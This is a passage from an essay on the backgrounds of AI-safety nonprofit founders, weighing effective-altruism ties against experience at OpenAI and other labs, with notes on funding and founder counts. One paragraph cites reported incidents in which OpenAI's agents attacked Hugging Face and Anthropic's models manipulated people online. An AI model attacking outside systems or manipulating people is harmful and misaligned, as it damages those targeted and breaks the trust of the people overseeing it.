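The argument for an industry network starts with what the founders learned at work. Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020, when it had about 180 employees, and about a week later his manager told him that a group was leaving to start Anthropic. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described two or three months in which people kept leaving, including Christiano, and nobody knew how many more would go.

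Adler's job at OpenAI was to decide which uses of its models were acceptable and how to detect the unacceptable ones. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when a competitor allowed something without a particular safeguard, OpenAI took this seriously in deciding whether to allow it too. Each company could reason that its own decision added little risk, and standards could fall at all of them. In April 2025 Adler published an essay arguing that the industry should not rely on a "race to the top" and needed minimum safety practices. A year later he and Hedley launched a nonprofit to write standards. An engineer who had watched competitors copy each other's shortcuts could conclude that the industry needed such standards without having heard of effective altruism.

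OpenAI also brought several founders together. After working on GPT-4, Adler moved to the governance team, where he and Rosie Campbell led tests for dangerous capabilities. He later worked on AGI readiness, the subject of a team that Brundage led. Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI during part of the same period, so three of the roster's founders worked in the same small area of one company. Campbell and Adler later reviewed *AI 2027* for Kokotajlo, and Adler coauthored Brundage's paper on auditing. At least for Adler, these connections seem to have come from working at OpenAI.

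Worry about AI's dangers has also spread. A photo caption in Bloomberg's report on Sampura's launch described safety researchers as beginning to band together out of frustration with how fast companies are developing AI. In explaining his move to METR, Benton cited recent events, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and cases in which Anthropic's models manipulated people online. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. He also feared that humanity might not survive the arrival of superintelligence. Effective altruists have argued for years that it might not, but someone can now reach that view from incident reports. Holding it is therefore weaker evidence of a background in effective altruism than it was in 2021.

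On this reading, EA money is common because few other donors would take a risk on a new safety nonprofit. Coefficient's support for Jain is then much like a bank's loan to a business, and isn't evidence of Jain's social ties to EA. But Coefficient does more than a bank usually would, because it also encourages people to be more ambitious.

The biggest gap in this argument is that the lab alumni have few institutions of their own. They have signed letters together, read each other's drafts and given some money to AVERI, but they have not built an equivalent of GovAI's residency, SFF's grant process or Constellation's offices. A founder who needs any of those has to go to people who mostly come from EA or the circle around it. There is good evidence of shared jobs and experience among the OpenAI alumni, but Sampura's two founders are the only similar case from DeepMind.

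Effective altruism explains more than the labs do about why the founders of 2021 to 2025 chose this work. Christiano and Kokotajlo already had their research interests when they joined OpenAI, and Barnes built METR inside Christiano's organization. The labs explain more about the founders of 2026, because Adler, Jain and Hunter-Torricke learned at work about the problems they now want to solve. Irving is harder to place. He has no known prior tie to effective altruism, but Coefficient supplied all the known money for his nonprofit, the largest on the roster.

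Anthropic could reverse this trend. Its founders and many of its early staff have long-standing ties to EA, but none of the founders on the roster has come from Anthropic yet. If its employees start three nonprofits over the next few years and two of those founders have prior EA ties, the strict share would rise from three in nine (33 percent) to five in twelve (42 percent). New founders from DeepMind's engineering teams would probably lower it.
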